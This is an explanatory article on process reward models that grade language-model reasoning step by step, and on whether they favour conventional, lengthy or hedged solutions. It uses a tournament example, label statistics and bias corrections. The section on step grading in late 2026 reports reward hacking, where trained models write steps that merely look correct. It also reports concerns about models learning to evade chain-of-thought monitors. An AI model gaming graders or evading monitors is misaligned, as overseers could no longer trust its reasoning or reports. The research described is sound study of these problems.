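# Does step-by-step grading favour conventional, wordy or hedged reasoning?

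## What step-by-step grading is and how it could favour a style

Step-by-step grading means scoring each step of a piece of written reasoning instead of only the final answer. Researchers developed it for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, which often write out their working before they answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) gives two reasons for it. First, one logical error can derail a long solution, and scoring each step shows where the error is. Second, a model rewarded only for right answers often reaches them by wrong reasoning.

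However, the grader has to read the working and may respond to how it is written as well as whether it is right. Reasoning that looks careful, with standard methods, long explanations and many qualifications, could then score higher than sound reasoning that is short, intuitive or unfamiliar.

### One problem, three solutions

Thirty-seven players enter a knockout tournament. The loser of each match goes out, no match ends in a draw, and in a round with an odd number of players one of them goes through without playing. How many matches does it take to find the winner?

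The standard solution counts round by round:

1. Round one has 18 matches and leaves 19 players.
2. Round two has 9 matches and leaves 10.
3. Round three has 5 matches and leaves 5.
4. Round four has 2 matches and leaves 3.
5. Round five has 1 match and leaves 2.
6. The final is 1 more match.
7. 18 + 9 + 5 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 36.

A wordy solution might do the same count but stop to check and qualify as it goes:

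1. We should probably count round by round, although another method may exist.
2. Since 37 is odd, one player presumably sits out round one, which would give 18 matches and leave 19 players.
3. Check: 18 matches use 36 players, and 36 + 1 = 37, as it should be.

It goes on like this through all six rounds, with a claim and a check for each, then adds up the matches and adds them up again. That makes fifteen lines. The brief solution needs one:

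1. Every match knocks out exactly one player, and 36 players have to go, so it takes 36 matches.

All three are correct, and all three are sound.

A *step* is a segment of a solution that gets its own score. If each line is a step, the standard solution has seven steps, the wordy solution has fifteen and the brief solution has one. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to write one step per line to make this division easy. Other developers divide the text differently. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), lists methods that merge neighbouring steps and one that splits the text according to the model's confidence.

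The *grader* is whoever or whatever gives the scores. It can be a person, or a language model with a prompt that tells it what to look for. It can also be a *process reward model* (PRM), a model trained to score each step of a solution. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, a PRM takes the problem $p$, the steps so far and the new step $\tau_i$, and returns a number:

$$r_i = R(p, \tau_{1:i-1}, \tau_i)$$

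The score of line 3 in the wordy solution therefore depends on lines 1 and 2 but on nothing that comes later. In the PRM that Lightman and colleagues built, the score is an estimated probability that the step is correct. The model was trained on labels from people who marked a step as positive when they found it "correct and reasonable", and taste can affect what people find reasonable.

An *outcome reward* is one score for the final answer or the whole response. A program that checks whether the last number is 36 gives all three tournament solutions full marks. A PRM returns seven numbers for one solution, fifteen for another and one for the third. An *aggregation rule*, such as the product or the minimum, must turn each set into a single score before the solutions can be compared.

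### Where the scores act

The model that writes the solutions is called the *policy*. Step scores can be used to choose among its solutions without changing the policy itself. In *best-of-N selection*, the policy writes N solutions to the same problem and the one with the highest score becomes the answer. Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM this way on 500 competition problems, with up to 1,860 sampled solutions for each. Choosing by PRM score gave the right answer on 78.2% of the problems. At every value of N, it beat both choosing by an outcome-trained reward model and majority voting among the answers, and its lead grew with N. On recent school and competition exams that the models could not have seen, with 100 samples per question, accuracy was 72.9% with the PRM, 63.8% with the outcome model and 61.3% with majority voting.

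Those are good results, but they measure only whether the final answers are right. A PRM that always picked the fifteen-line tournament solution over the one-line solution would lose no points, so the test doesn't show which style of solution the PRM picked.

Scores can also steer a *search*. The policy writes several possible next steps, the grader scores them, and the program extends the promising ones and drops the rest. Best-of-N compares finished solutions, but a search uses the scores while solutions are still being written. Suppose one candidate opens with "Round one has 18 matches" and another with "Count the losers instead of the matches". The second is the start of the better solution, but it has not yet produced a number and looks like a change of subject. If the grader scores it lower, the search may drop it before the solution is complete, whereas best-of-N would have let it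 finish.

In *reinforcement learning*, the scores change the policy itself. The policy writes solutions, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring solutions more likely. A small difference in score can build up, because the adjusted policy writes the next batch, which already contains more of whatever earned the higher score. Liu and colleagues describe a related use, in which a reward model filters a policy's solutions and developers train a model on those that pass. This can also carry any bias in the grader into the next model.

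### Scoring a style higher and producing more of it

Discussions of bias in grading often conflate the grader's preference with a selection effect, though either can occur without the other. The grader's preference here means only a difference in scores: it gives one style a higher score than another when the content is the same. A selection effect occurs when the whole procedure of policy, grader, aggregation rule and training algorithm produces more of a style than the policy wrote to begin with.

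Suppose a policy writes half its tournament-type solutions in the wordy style and half in the brief style, and that 80% of the wordy ones and 50% of the brief ones are correct. A perfect grader picks at random among the correct solutions, whatever their style. With enough samples to choose from, about 62% of its picks will be wordy, since 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.25) ≈ 0.62. Someone who only measured length before and after grading would conclude that the grader favours long answers, even though every correct solution had the same chance of being picked.

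A model can drift towards long, self-checking reasoning even when nobody grades its steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards only for a correct final answer and for putting reasoning and answer in the required format. Over training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew much longer and came to include more verification, reflection and alternative approaches, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in its reflections. Because accuracy and checking rose together, it is unclear from this run how much the checking contributed to the accuracy.

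The training formula can matter as much as the grader. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used the same PRM to train language models on maths with two ways of crediting a step for the scores that follow it. When they added up the scores, the models learned to write preliminary thinking and leave the problem unsolved. Using the lowest score instead avoided this failure.

The reverse case, a preference without an effect, is easy to construct. If a policy writes only brief solutions, a grader's fondness for long ones has nothing to choose. The same holds in some forms of training. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization, samples a group of solutions to each question (16 in the R1-Zero run) and converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which decides how strongly the model moves towards or away from that solution:

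$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If every solution in a group gets the same bonus for wordiness, the group's mean rises by that bonus and the spread stays the same, so no solution's advantage changes. The bonus affects the advantages only when some solutions get more of it than others.

The test for a preference follows from the definition: change only the style, hold correctness fixed, and compare the scores. If $\tau^A$ and $\tau^B$ are two versions of the same solution to problem $p$, the quantity to measure is the average of

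$$R(p, \tau^B) - R(p, \tau^A)$$

over many such pairs, where $R$ now stands for the score of the whole solution. It is not enough to observe that long solutions score higher in a collection, because the long ones may also be right more often.

A positive result can arise simply because a PRM is estimating the probability of correctness. The model will use any clue that helped in its training data, so if steps containing "probably" were wrong more often there, it may give such steps lower scores wherever they occur. This may even improve its estimates on average. But a correct step containing the word is still penalised for its style, and the paired test is designed to detect that penalty.

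### Conventional, wordy and hedged are separate properties

The wordy tournament solution was also hedged and also conventional, and for that reason it would make a poor test case. If it won, nobody could tell which property had won for it. The three need separate comparisons:

| Style | What changes | What has to stay fixed | Example from the tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | The method | Correctness and completeness | Counting rounds against counting losers |
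| Wordy | The number of words or steps | The claims and their justification | "Round one has 18 matches" against three sentences that establish the same thing |
| Hedged | The writer's stated commitment | The claim itself | "It takes 36 matches" against "It probably takes 36 matches" |

Conventional, wordy and hedged reasoning don't always occur together. The seven-line solution is conventional without being wordy or hedged. "Probably 36, since every match knocks out one player" is hedged, brief and less conventional. A grader might well reward extra explanation and penalise "probably". If so, an overall verdict that it favours careful-looking reasoning would be right about wordiness but wrong about hedging.

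Hedging is also different from checking. A hedge such as "This may be wrong" lowers the writer's commitment to a claim. A *checking step* such as "18 matches use 36 players, and 36 + 1 = 37" verifies an earlier line without asserting a new result or expressing doubt. A grader could easily treat the two differently.

Some comparisons isolate style better than others. Inserting "probably" into a line changes nothing else. Lengthening a solution usually adds steps, so the result can depend on whether one compares single steps or whole solutions. Changing the method is the hardest case, because counting losers and counting rounds have almost nothing in common except the answer. A low score for the unfamiliar method may come from the grader's bias against it or from a failure to follow it. The solution loses the same marks either way, but a stronger grader might fix the second problem without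 fixing the first.

### Step grading in late 2026

How much any of this matters depends on who still grades steps, and for what. People who say the method failed usually cite *DeepSeek-R1*, which lists process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons: a fine-grained step is hard to define in general reasoning, the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, and a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model being trained raises its score without doing the task better. PRMs also need repeated retraining. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the hack as learning to write steps that "look correct" to the PRM, which is close to the question of style.

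The same DeepSeek researchers still found PRMs useful for reranking finished answers and guiding a search. They objected only to using them in large-scale reinforcement learning, where the gains did not justify the extra computation and the risk of reward hacking. After comparing published results, Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that PRMs often do better than outcome models in selection and search when reliable step scores are available, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear.

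"Inevitably" also looks too strong. Using the lowest-score formula, Cheng and colleagues matched the performance of training on checked answers in about 30% as many training steps. But their best model in these experiments was trained on a mixture in which a tenth of the data had checked answers, so even in this favourable case they relied on an outcome reward to limit the hacking. That reward isn't available for tasks with no checkable answer, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists creative writing as a task where outcome rewards alone may not be enough.

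A developer can choose which graders are given a model's reasoning, as DeepSeek did. For general tasks, its helpfulness reward model evaluated only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning behind it. To limit length bias, the team matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses in that reward model's training data. The safety reward model also evaluated the reasoning, but neither model scored individual steps.

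OpenAI has since proposed a stricter separation in its initial guidelines for training its most advanced models, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This is meant to keep models from learning to evade the monitors that check this reasoning for signs of misconduct. The recommendation covers only reinforcement learning, and its publication does not prove that every training run complies. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that the company evaluates, during training and again before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

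Keeping graders away from the reasoning has proved difficult. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several lapses at Anthropic ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). In the most recent, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during work on its Claude Mythos model. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This was not step-by-step grading, since exposure to a reward function does not mean that every line gets its own score, but it shows that a grader can influence how a model writes out its reasoning even when the developer did not intend it.

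A ban on reading the chain of thought would also leave a lot of step-by-step grading in place. When the task is to produce a proof or a worked solution, the reasoning is the answer, so a grader can still check it line by line.

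## How step labels are made and what they miss

A PRM learns to score steps from labelled examples, so a preference in the labels can carry over into its scores. Developers get step labels from people, from a second model that tries to finish the solution, or from a language model prompted to judge each step. Each source makes different mistakes on steps that are correct but unusual, terse or hard to follow.

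### Human labels

Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions to competition maths problems. Labelers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. Under the rules in the appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and "contains only computations that can be verified easily". A positive step meets the same conditions and makes progress towards the solution. A step that fails any of the shared conditions is negative.

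A correct step that is hard to check is therefore negative by definition. Under the full instructions for the main phase of labelling, a labeler should need no more than about 30 seconds to verify a good step, or somewhat longer if rusty in that area of maths. If checking a step took paper and pencil, the step was bad because its writer had not explained it well enough. The one-line tournament solution would pass easily. Labelers could look up a theorem with a quick web search, but a step that relied on anything more obscure was also bad, so a one-line appeal to a little-known theorem would get the same label as an arithmetic error.

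A step that repeats the problem, offers encouragement or stalls is labelled neutral, and Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive when they scored solutions. They chose this because it gave the best result, though the margin was small (78.2% of problems solved, against 77.4% with neutral steps counted as negative). A redundant step is therefore not penalised individually, even though a correct step can be labelled negative for being too compressed.

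The rules penalise unusual methods less than unexplained ones. The researchers showed labelers the final answer but no model solution, to avoid biasing them towards one path. Labelers could mark a step as good if a smart person might reasonably try it, even if it later turned out to be the wrong direction. The finished PRM could also recognise rare solutions. The policy simplified tan 100° + 4 sin 100° correctly only about once in a thousand attempts, and the PRM still ranked a correct solution first. On another problem, the PRM rated as correct a factorisation that used the Sophie Germain identity, a trick for expressions of the form $a^4 + 4b^4$. The researchers picked these examples by hand, and both solutions write out every identity and substitution. They are evidence that the PRM can accept a rare method when the working is explicit, but a terse solution by the same method might have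 scored lower.

The choice of solutions to label could add a further bias. In the main phase, the researchers ranked solutions with their current PRM and sent labelers the highest-scoring ones that had wrong answers. This helps find steps that the PRM overrates but is less likely to find steps that it underrates. A correct solution that scores low because its method is unusual meets neither criterion for selection. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer, so if an early PRM scored some style too low, later rounds of labelling had few chances to correct it.

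### Rollout labels

Human labels are expensive, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an automatic procedure. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, a *completer* model continues the solution from that step $N$ times, and a program compares each final answer $a_j$ with the known answer $a^*$. The result is a *rollout label*, which comes in two forms. The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed:

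$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step and trained their PRM on hard labels.

Nobody has to follow the step within 30 seconds under this scheme. But the completer has to be able to do something with it, and that can put an unfamiliar method at a disadvantage. Let $r$ be the probability that a single continuation from the step reaches the right answer. If the continuations are independent, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, which is also how *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) models these labels. The probability that all of them fail is

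$$P(\text{hard label} = 0) = (1-r)^N$$

A step's label depends on the completer's skill as well as on the step's validity. Suppose a valid step begins an unfamiliar method and the completer succeeds from there 10% of the time. With eight rollouts, the chance that none succeeds is $0.9^8$, or about 43%, and the procedure then labels the valid step as wrong. If a valid step begins a method that the completer handles well, with a 50% success rate, that chance is $0.5^8$, or about 0.4%.

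| Completer's success rate from a valid step | Labelled wrong with 4 rollouts | With 8 rollouts | With 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 19% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 3% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.4% | practically 0% |

Soft labels don't solve the problem. The two steps would average 0.10 and 0.50 with soft labels, a gap of 0.40, and 0.57 and 0.996 with hard labels, a gap of 0.43. A PRM trained on many such steps will tend to learn these averages with either kind of label. The problem gets worse over a longer stretch of unfamiliar work, since three steps in a row at a 10% success rate all get a positive hard label only 18% of the time.

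With more rollouts, more valid steps would get a positive label, but so would more wrong ones. As *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) points out, a completer can repair an error and still reach the right answer. A wrong step that the completer repairs 10% of the time gets a positive label in 57% of cases, the same rate as the valid step in the example. When Wang and colleagues checked hard labels against 160 steps they had annotated by hand, accuracy reached 86% with four rollouts and fell as they added more. They attributed the fall to these false positives.

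The other obstacle is computing time. In *Beyond the First Error* (2025), generating eight completions for each of nearly a million steps took about 23,000 hours on A100 chips. Reducing the 43% error to 5% would take 29 completions per step, and over 80,000 hours if computing time grew in proportion.

The 10% in this derivation is an assumption, and the real penalty on unfamiliar methods might be smaller for two reasons. First, the completer doesn't have to stick with the method. After "Count the losers instead of the matches", it could go back to counting rounds and reach 36, and the step would get a positive label. Second, a low success rate may reflect a hard problem. If the completer succeeds in only 10% of attempts when given no steps, a conventional opening that doesn't help it is labelled wrong as often as the unfamiliar one.

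*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework* proposes correcting for difficulty by dividing the success rate after the step by the success rate with no steps. A valid step that leaves the success rate on a hard problem at 10% then gets a ratio of 1. But if an unfamiliar method lowers the completer's success rate from 60% to 10%, the ratio is one sixth, so the correction doesn't remove the penalty for unfamiliarity.

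### Evidence on rejected valid steps

A direct test would take steps from familiar and unfamiliar methods, all confirmed as valid by mathematicians, and compare how often rollouts label each kind as wrong. No such test seems to have been published. Existing research does show that the labels depend heavily on the completer. *SCAN* (2025) attributes the noise in rollout labels mainly to the completer's limitations, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes the labels as highly sensitive to the model that writes the continuations. Wang and colleagues also trained a completer without the questions that their 160 test steps came from. Its labels were markedly worse, and they concluded that a completer should ideally learn the questions in advance. This is evidence that familiarity with the question helps, but not specifically that familiarity with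 the method does.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) comes closest to testing the derivation. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained PRMs on labels from different sources and tested them on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which annotators have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. A PRM has to accept the correct solutions and find the first error in the others.

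| Source of the training labels | School problems: correct solutions accepted | Olympiad problems: correct solutions accepted | Olympiad problems: first errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Wang and colleagues' data) | 95.9% | 93.8% | 7.4% |
| Rollouts (Qwen's data) | 91.2% | 41.3% | 12.7% |
| Prompted language model (Qwen's data) | 99.0% | 97.1% | 24.7% |
| People (PRM800K) | 95.3% | 87.3% | 35.7% |

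The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison, because the problems and solutions were the same and only the labels differed. On olympiad problems, the PRM with rollout labels accepted fewer than half of the correct solutions, while the one with labels from a prompted model accepted 97%. On school problems, both accepted more than 90%. The derivation predicts roughly this pattern, since a completer fails more often on hard problems and its failures become negative labels. In an earlier trial with Qwen's rollout labels, the acceptance rate on olympiad problems was even lower, at 28% with hard labels and 29% with soft ones.

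The first row fits less well. Wang and colleagues used a weaker completer, which should produce more false rejections, yet the PRM trained on their data accepted nearly everything, including most of the wrong solutions. They drew their problems from easier collections, which may partly explain this. The Qwen results support the claim that rollout labels can make a PRM reject correct work, but they don't establish that unfamiliar methods are affected most, because none of these figures separates unusual solutions from ordinary ones.

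Zhang and colleagues also varied how many successes out of eight a step needed to count as correct. Performance was best when one success was enough, and it fell as they raised the threshold. This would make sense if many valid steps have low success rates, because a stricter threshold would mislabel more of them.

A developer who looked only at final answers could easily miss this. In best-of-8 selection, averaged over seven sets of problems, the PRM trained on Qwen's rollout labels did slightly better (65.9%) than those trained on labels from the prompted model (65.3%) and from people (64.9%). Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the fact that rollout labels predict whether a solution will reach the right answer, which helps in choosing between solutions, while the error-finding test requires judging whether the current step is right.

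### Labels from a prompted model, and a filter that needs agreement

Zhang and colleagues got step labels by prompting Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, to verify every step. The resulting PRM accepted 95% to 99% of correct solutions across the four parts of ProcessBench, but found only 22% to 44% of first errors. It was mainly too lenient, so labels from a prompted model seem less likely to penalise unusual solutions wrongly than labels from a struggling completer's rollouts.

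This depends on the model, though. When the same team prompted models to grade solutions directly, GPT-4o rejected 42% of the correct olympiad solutions, while o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, rejected 4%. Both models date from 2024 and current ones are far stronger, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

A language model can also supply labels without writing a verdict. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, insert a plus or minus sign after each step and read off the probability that the model gives to each sign. The score for the hypothesis that the first error is at step $j$ is

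$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+}$$

The score is high when the model assigns a high probability to a plus sign after every earlier step and to a minus sign after step $j$. The researchers score several solutions together and train a PRM to pick out the error positions with high scores, without human labels or checked answers. On ProcessBench, this PRM was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the same base model judging each solution separately. But they say scores of this kind measure consistency with what the model learned in pretraining. If standard solutions were more common in the pretraining text, the model might rate a familiar step as more plausible than an equally valid unfamiliar one, though the researchers didn't test for this.

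Zhang and colleagues' remedy was a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if the rollout labels and the prompted model's labels put the first error at the same step or both show no error. The filter kept about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on that 40% was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as one trained on the prompted model's labels for the full set.

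The filter probably does discard unusual valid steps, but it also stops many of them from entering the training data as errors. Take a correct solution with one unusual step, which the rollouts label wrong 43% of the time, and assume that the prompted model wrongly rejects the step 20% of the time, independently of the rollouts. Then:

- both sources accept the solution in 46% of cases, and it stays in the data as correct;
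- both reject the step in 9% of cases, and it stays in the data as an error;
- they disagree in 46% of cases, and the whole solution goes.

The filter would keep only 54% of the unusual solutions, and 16% of those would carry a false error label, down from 43% without the filter. It would keep about 95% of conventional solutions, for which the error rates are 0.4% from the rollouts and 5% from the prompted model. The PRM would therefore be trained on fewer false error labels for unusual solutions, but also on fewer unusual solutions.

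The 20% and the 5% are invented, and the assumption of independence is optimistic, since Zhang and colleagues took both the completer and the judge from the Qwen family. Two related models may well fail on the same unusual step, and the false label would then pass the filter. Still, filtering seems to help overall. The 7-billion-parameter PRM they trained on filtered data and released accepted 85.5% of correct olympiad solutions, compared with 41.3% for the PRM trained on unfiltered rollout labels. It is unknown whether the 14.5% it rejected are mostly unconventional.

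### Mostly positive labels and overcrediting

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that accepting bad steps is a bigger problem than rejecting good ones, the concern discussed so far. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct although few of the solutions are, because a failed solution usually contains many correct steps before its first error. They argue that a PRM trained on mostly positive labels learns to give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, a problem they call overcrediting.

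On PRMBench, another test of step-level grading, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps and rejected 4.3% of the correct ones. Agrawal and colleagues then trained it further with PRISM, a method that rewards the PRM for ranking a good next step above a bad one from the same point in a solution. After this training, it accepted 47.1% of the wrong steps and rejected 12.7% of the correct ones.

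There is good evidence that this PRM overcredits steps, but the imbalance is a less convincing explanation. The Qwen PRM was trained on filtered rollout labels, not PRM800K, so the 73.1% figure does not describe its training data. When Agrawal and colleagues trained it further on equal numbers of good and bad steps but still scored each step separately, the false-positive rate fell only from 69.3% to 67.0%. Most of the improvement came from comparing steps directly and adding harder examples. Not every PRM overcredits, since in their comparison GenPRM-7B, which writes out its verdicts, rejected 74% of the wrong steps but accepted only 52% of the correct ones.

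PRISM makes its harder examples by taking a later step from the same solution and presenting it as a bad continuation of an earlier point. In its example, a solution to a quadratic equation states the final root before the simplifications that lead to it. The root may be right, but the training pair ranks it below the expected next step. This matters for brief reasoning because the label penalises jumping ahead, whether or not the jump is valid.

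This could be one reason why PRISM rejects three times as many correct steps as before, though Agrawal and colleagues don't break those rejections down by type. On the olympiad part of ProcessBench, the share of correct solutions that the PRM accepted fell from 85.5% to 72.6% by the last training round they report, while the share of first errors it found rose only from 54.6% to 58.5%. (The column headings in their table appear to be swapped, judging by Zhang and colleagues' figures for the same PRM.)

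Agrawal and colleagues accept this trade because they think the two kinds of error have very different costs. A false negative, in their view, mainly slows exploration, since the system has to look for another correct solution. A false positive sends it in the wrong direction. They prove a version of this for best-of-N selection with a grader that only accepts or rejects. Let $p$ be the share of sampled solutions that are correct, $\alpha$ the grader's false-positive rate and $\beta$ its false-negative rate. If $\beta = 0$, the chance of selecting a correct solution approaches

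$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\alpha}$$

as $N$ grows. With 20% of solutions correct and a grader that accepts 30% of the wrong ones, accuracy can never rise above 45%. If instead the grader accepts no wrong solutions but rejects 40% of the correct ones, accuracy still approaches 100%.

If the argument holds, a penalty on unusual steps is fairly cheap. But the proof treats each kind of error in the absence of the other, and real graders make both. The general formula in their appendix gives the limit for that case:

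$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha}$$

Adding the 40% false-negative rate to the 30% false-positive rate lowers the ceiling from 45% to 33%. When a grader accepts some wrong solutions, rejecting correct ones slows the search and also raises the share of accepted solutions that are wrong.

Slowness can also do harm in itself. If the policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, as in Lightman and colleagues' trigonometric example, 100 samples have about a 9.5% chance of including a correct solution. If the grader rejects 43% of correct solutions, the chance of including one that it accepts falls to about 5.5%. If it rejects every solution by the only method that works, more samples don't help.

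The theorem is also only about accuracy. Suppose a grader never accepts a wrong solution, but rejects 43% of the correct solutions that use an unfamiliar method and 0.4% of those that use a familiar one. If the policy's correct solutions are split evenly between the two methods, accuracy still approaches 100%, but only 36% of the selected solutions will use the unfamiliar method.

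## Whether graders score wordier steps higher

Researchers first documented length bias in reward models that score a whole response. The usual references are two papers from 2023, *A Long Way to Go* by Singhal, Goyal and colleagues and *Loose Lips Sink Ships* by Shen, Zheng and colleagues. Both are about reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model learns from people's preferences and a policy then trains on its scores. Longer responses tended to get higher rewards whatever their quality. One remedy was to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every token (a word or part of a word). Shen and colleagues instead separated length from what people wanted by training a component to capture each.

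A PRM scores single steps, and a step can be longer in several ways. Take "Round one has 18 matches and leaves 19 players" from the tournament problem. A writer could:

- repeat the sentence word for word;
- paraphrase it at greater length, as in "In the first round there are 18 matches to play, after which a total of 19 players remain in the tournament";
- put more into it, as in "Round one has 18 matches and leaves 19 players, round two has 9 and leaves 10, and round three has 5 and leaves 5".

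Three studies got different results on whether graders score longer steps higher. In one, lengthening the steps raised their scores, and in another it barely changed them. In the third, which compared unedited long and short steps, the grader was much harsher on the long ones. Lengthening a step with repetition or paraphrase tests for wordiness because it adds words but no claims, whereas new content also gives the grader more to check.

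### Scores that rose with length

In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) lengthened the steps in existing maths solutions and found that the same PRM consistently scored the longer steps higher. They either repeated each step word for word or had a DeepSeek model expand it slightly, with instructions to keep the meaning, the number of steps and any mistakes. They checked 300 rewritten sentences against the originals by hand, and 95.3% passed.

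A paired test like this is the right way to check for a preference, but Zheng and colleagues don't name the PRM, and they plot the change in scores without giving an average, so the size of the effect is unclear. The rewriting may also have changed more than the length. Two of the three models that wrote the solutions were small (7 and 13 billion parameters), and a DeepSeek rewrite of their work could be clearer as well as longer. Lengthening the solutions by repetition would rule this out, but the published plot shows the rewrites.

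Zheng and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. A step $S$ determines its own correctness $C$ and its own length $L$, and both influence the PRM's prediction $P$:

$$S \to C \to P \qquad\qquad S \to L \to P$$

A good PRM would use only the path through $C$, and the path through $L$ is the length bias. A fifth variable, $N$, covers everything else that might affect the prediction, such as fluency or the type of problem. Zheng and colleagues treat its effect as minor. But if the rewrites were also more fluent, they changed $N$ as well as $L$, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

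Zheng and colleagues say the bias comes from the training labels. This is plausible because the rules for PRM800K treated too little explanation more harshly than redundancy, so a PRM could learn from the labels that more explanation is safer. Zheng and colleagues also point out that a step of one or two words is less likely to express correct reasoning. Length would then be a useful clue to correctness in the training data, but it would be misleading when two steps differ only in wording.

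### What the corrections changed

Zheng and colleagues tried three corrections. The simplest is a length penalty, which subtracts a small amount $\alpha$ for each of the $\ell(x)$ tokens in a step $x$:

$$r^*(x) = r(x) - \alpha\,\ell(x)$$

Another is a bias estimator $b_\phi$, a small model that estimates how much of the score is due to length:

$$r^*(x) = r(x) - \lambda\, b_\phi(x)$$

They trained the estimator to minimise the correlation between the corrected scores and length, among correct steps and among incorrect ones.

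The most elaborate correction trains the PRM and the estimator together. The product $r\,\sigma(b_\phi)$ has to fit the correctness labels, where $\sigma$ squeezes the estimator's output into the range from 0 to 1. At the same time, training pushes $r$ to be independent of length and $b_\phi$ to follow it. (The researchers add noise to the estimator's input to stop it from learning about meaning.) When the PRM is in use, the corrected score is

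$$r^* = r\,\sigma(b_\phi) - c\,\sigma(b_\phi) = (r - c)\,\sigma(b_\phi)$$

With solutions from Llama-3-70B, the best value of $c$ was 1.1. Since $r$ lies between 0 and 1, $r - c$ is then always negative. If $b_\phi$ rises with length, as intended, the longer of two steps with the same $r$ always gets the lower corrected score. The correction therefore creates a preference for shorter steps instead of just removing a preference for longer ones.

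The researchers tested the corrections using best-of-16 selection, with 8 original solutions to each problem and 8 lengthened versions. They gave each solution the score of its lowest-scoring step. The table shows the results for solutions by Llama-3-70B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and GSM-Plus, a set of school problems.

| Correction | MATH500: correct | MATH500: mean length chosen | GSM-Plus: correct | GSM-Plus: mean length chosen |
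|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 556 | 71.0% | 325 |
| Length penalty | 43.2% or 44.8% | 495 | 71.5% | 300 |
| Bias estimator | 44.8% | 525 | 71.5% | 304 |
| Estimator and penalty | 48.0% | 370 | 72.1% | 259 |
| Joint training | 48.2% | 495 | 73.2% | 237 |
| Joint training and penalty | 49.2% | 313 | 73.8% | 203 |

The full method solved 22 more of the 500 competition problems and chose much shorter solutions. The length penalty alone shortened the chosen solutions without clearly improving accuracy. Zheng and colleagues report two MATH500 accuracies for the penalty alone, 44.8% in their main comparison and 43.2% in their breakdown by component. The breakdown's average over both datasets, 58.2%, is correct only if the MATH500 figure is 44.8%, so the penalty probably left accuracy on MATH500 unchanged. Much stronger penalties lowered accuracy, even for the full method, which fell to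 38.8% at 0.1 per token.

The drop in mean length from 556 to 313 tokens is not a reliable measure of the original bias, because accuracy and length did not improve together. Joint training without the penalty added 3.4 of the 4.4 points of accuracy but reduced the mean length only to 495 tokens. The penalty then removed another 182 tokens and added one more point. Choosing an original solution over its lengthened copy can't raise accuracy, because both have the same answer. The gain must come from choosing different solutions, and some of it may have nothing to do with length, since joint training also retrains the PRM.

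Second, the candidates' scores must often have been almost tied. When the researchers added a penalty of 0.00001 per token to the full method, the mean length on MATH500 fell from 495 to 351. At that rate, a hundred extra tokens lowers a step's score by only 0.001. If so small a difference changes which solution wins, a PRM with a negligible preference for length could pick long solutions much of the time, and a slight penalty could make an unbiased PRM pick short ones.

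The estimator and the penalty also work on existing PRMs without retraining them. With solutions by MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a small maths model, they shortened the choices on MATH500 for every PRM, but accuracy varied:

| PRM | Correct, before and after | Mean length chosen, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 36.4% → 39.4% | 649 → 338 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 32.6% → 32.6% | 381 → 300 |
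| EurusPRM | 43.2% → 42.0% | 324 → 240 |

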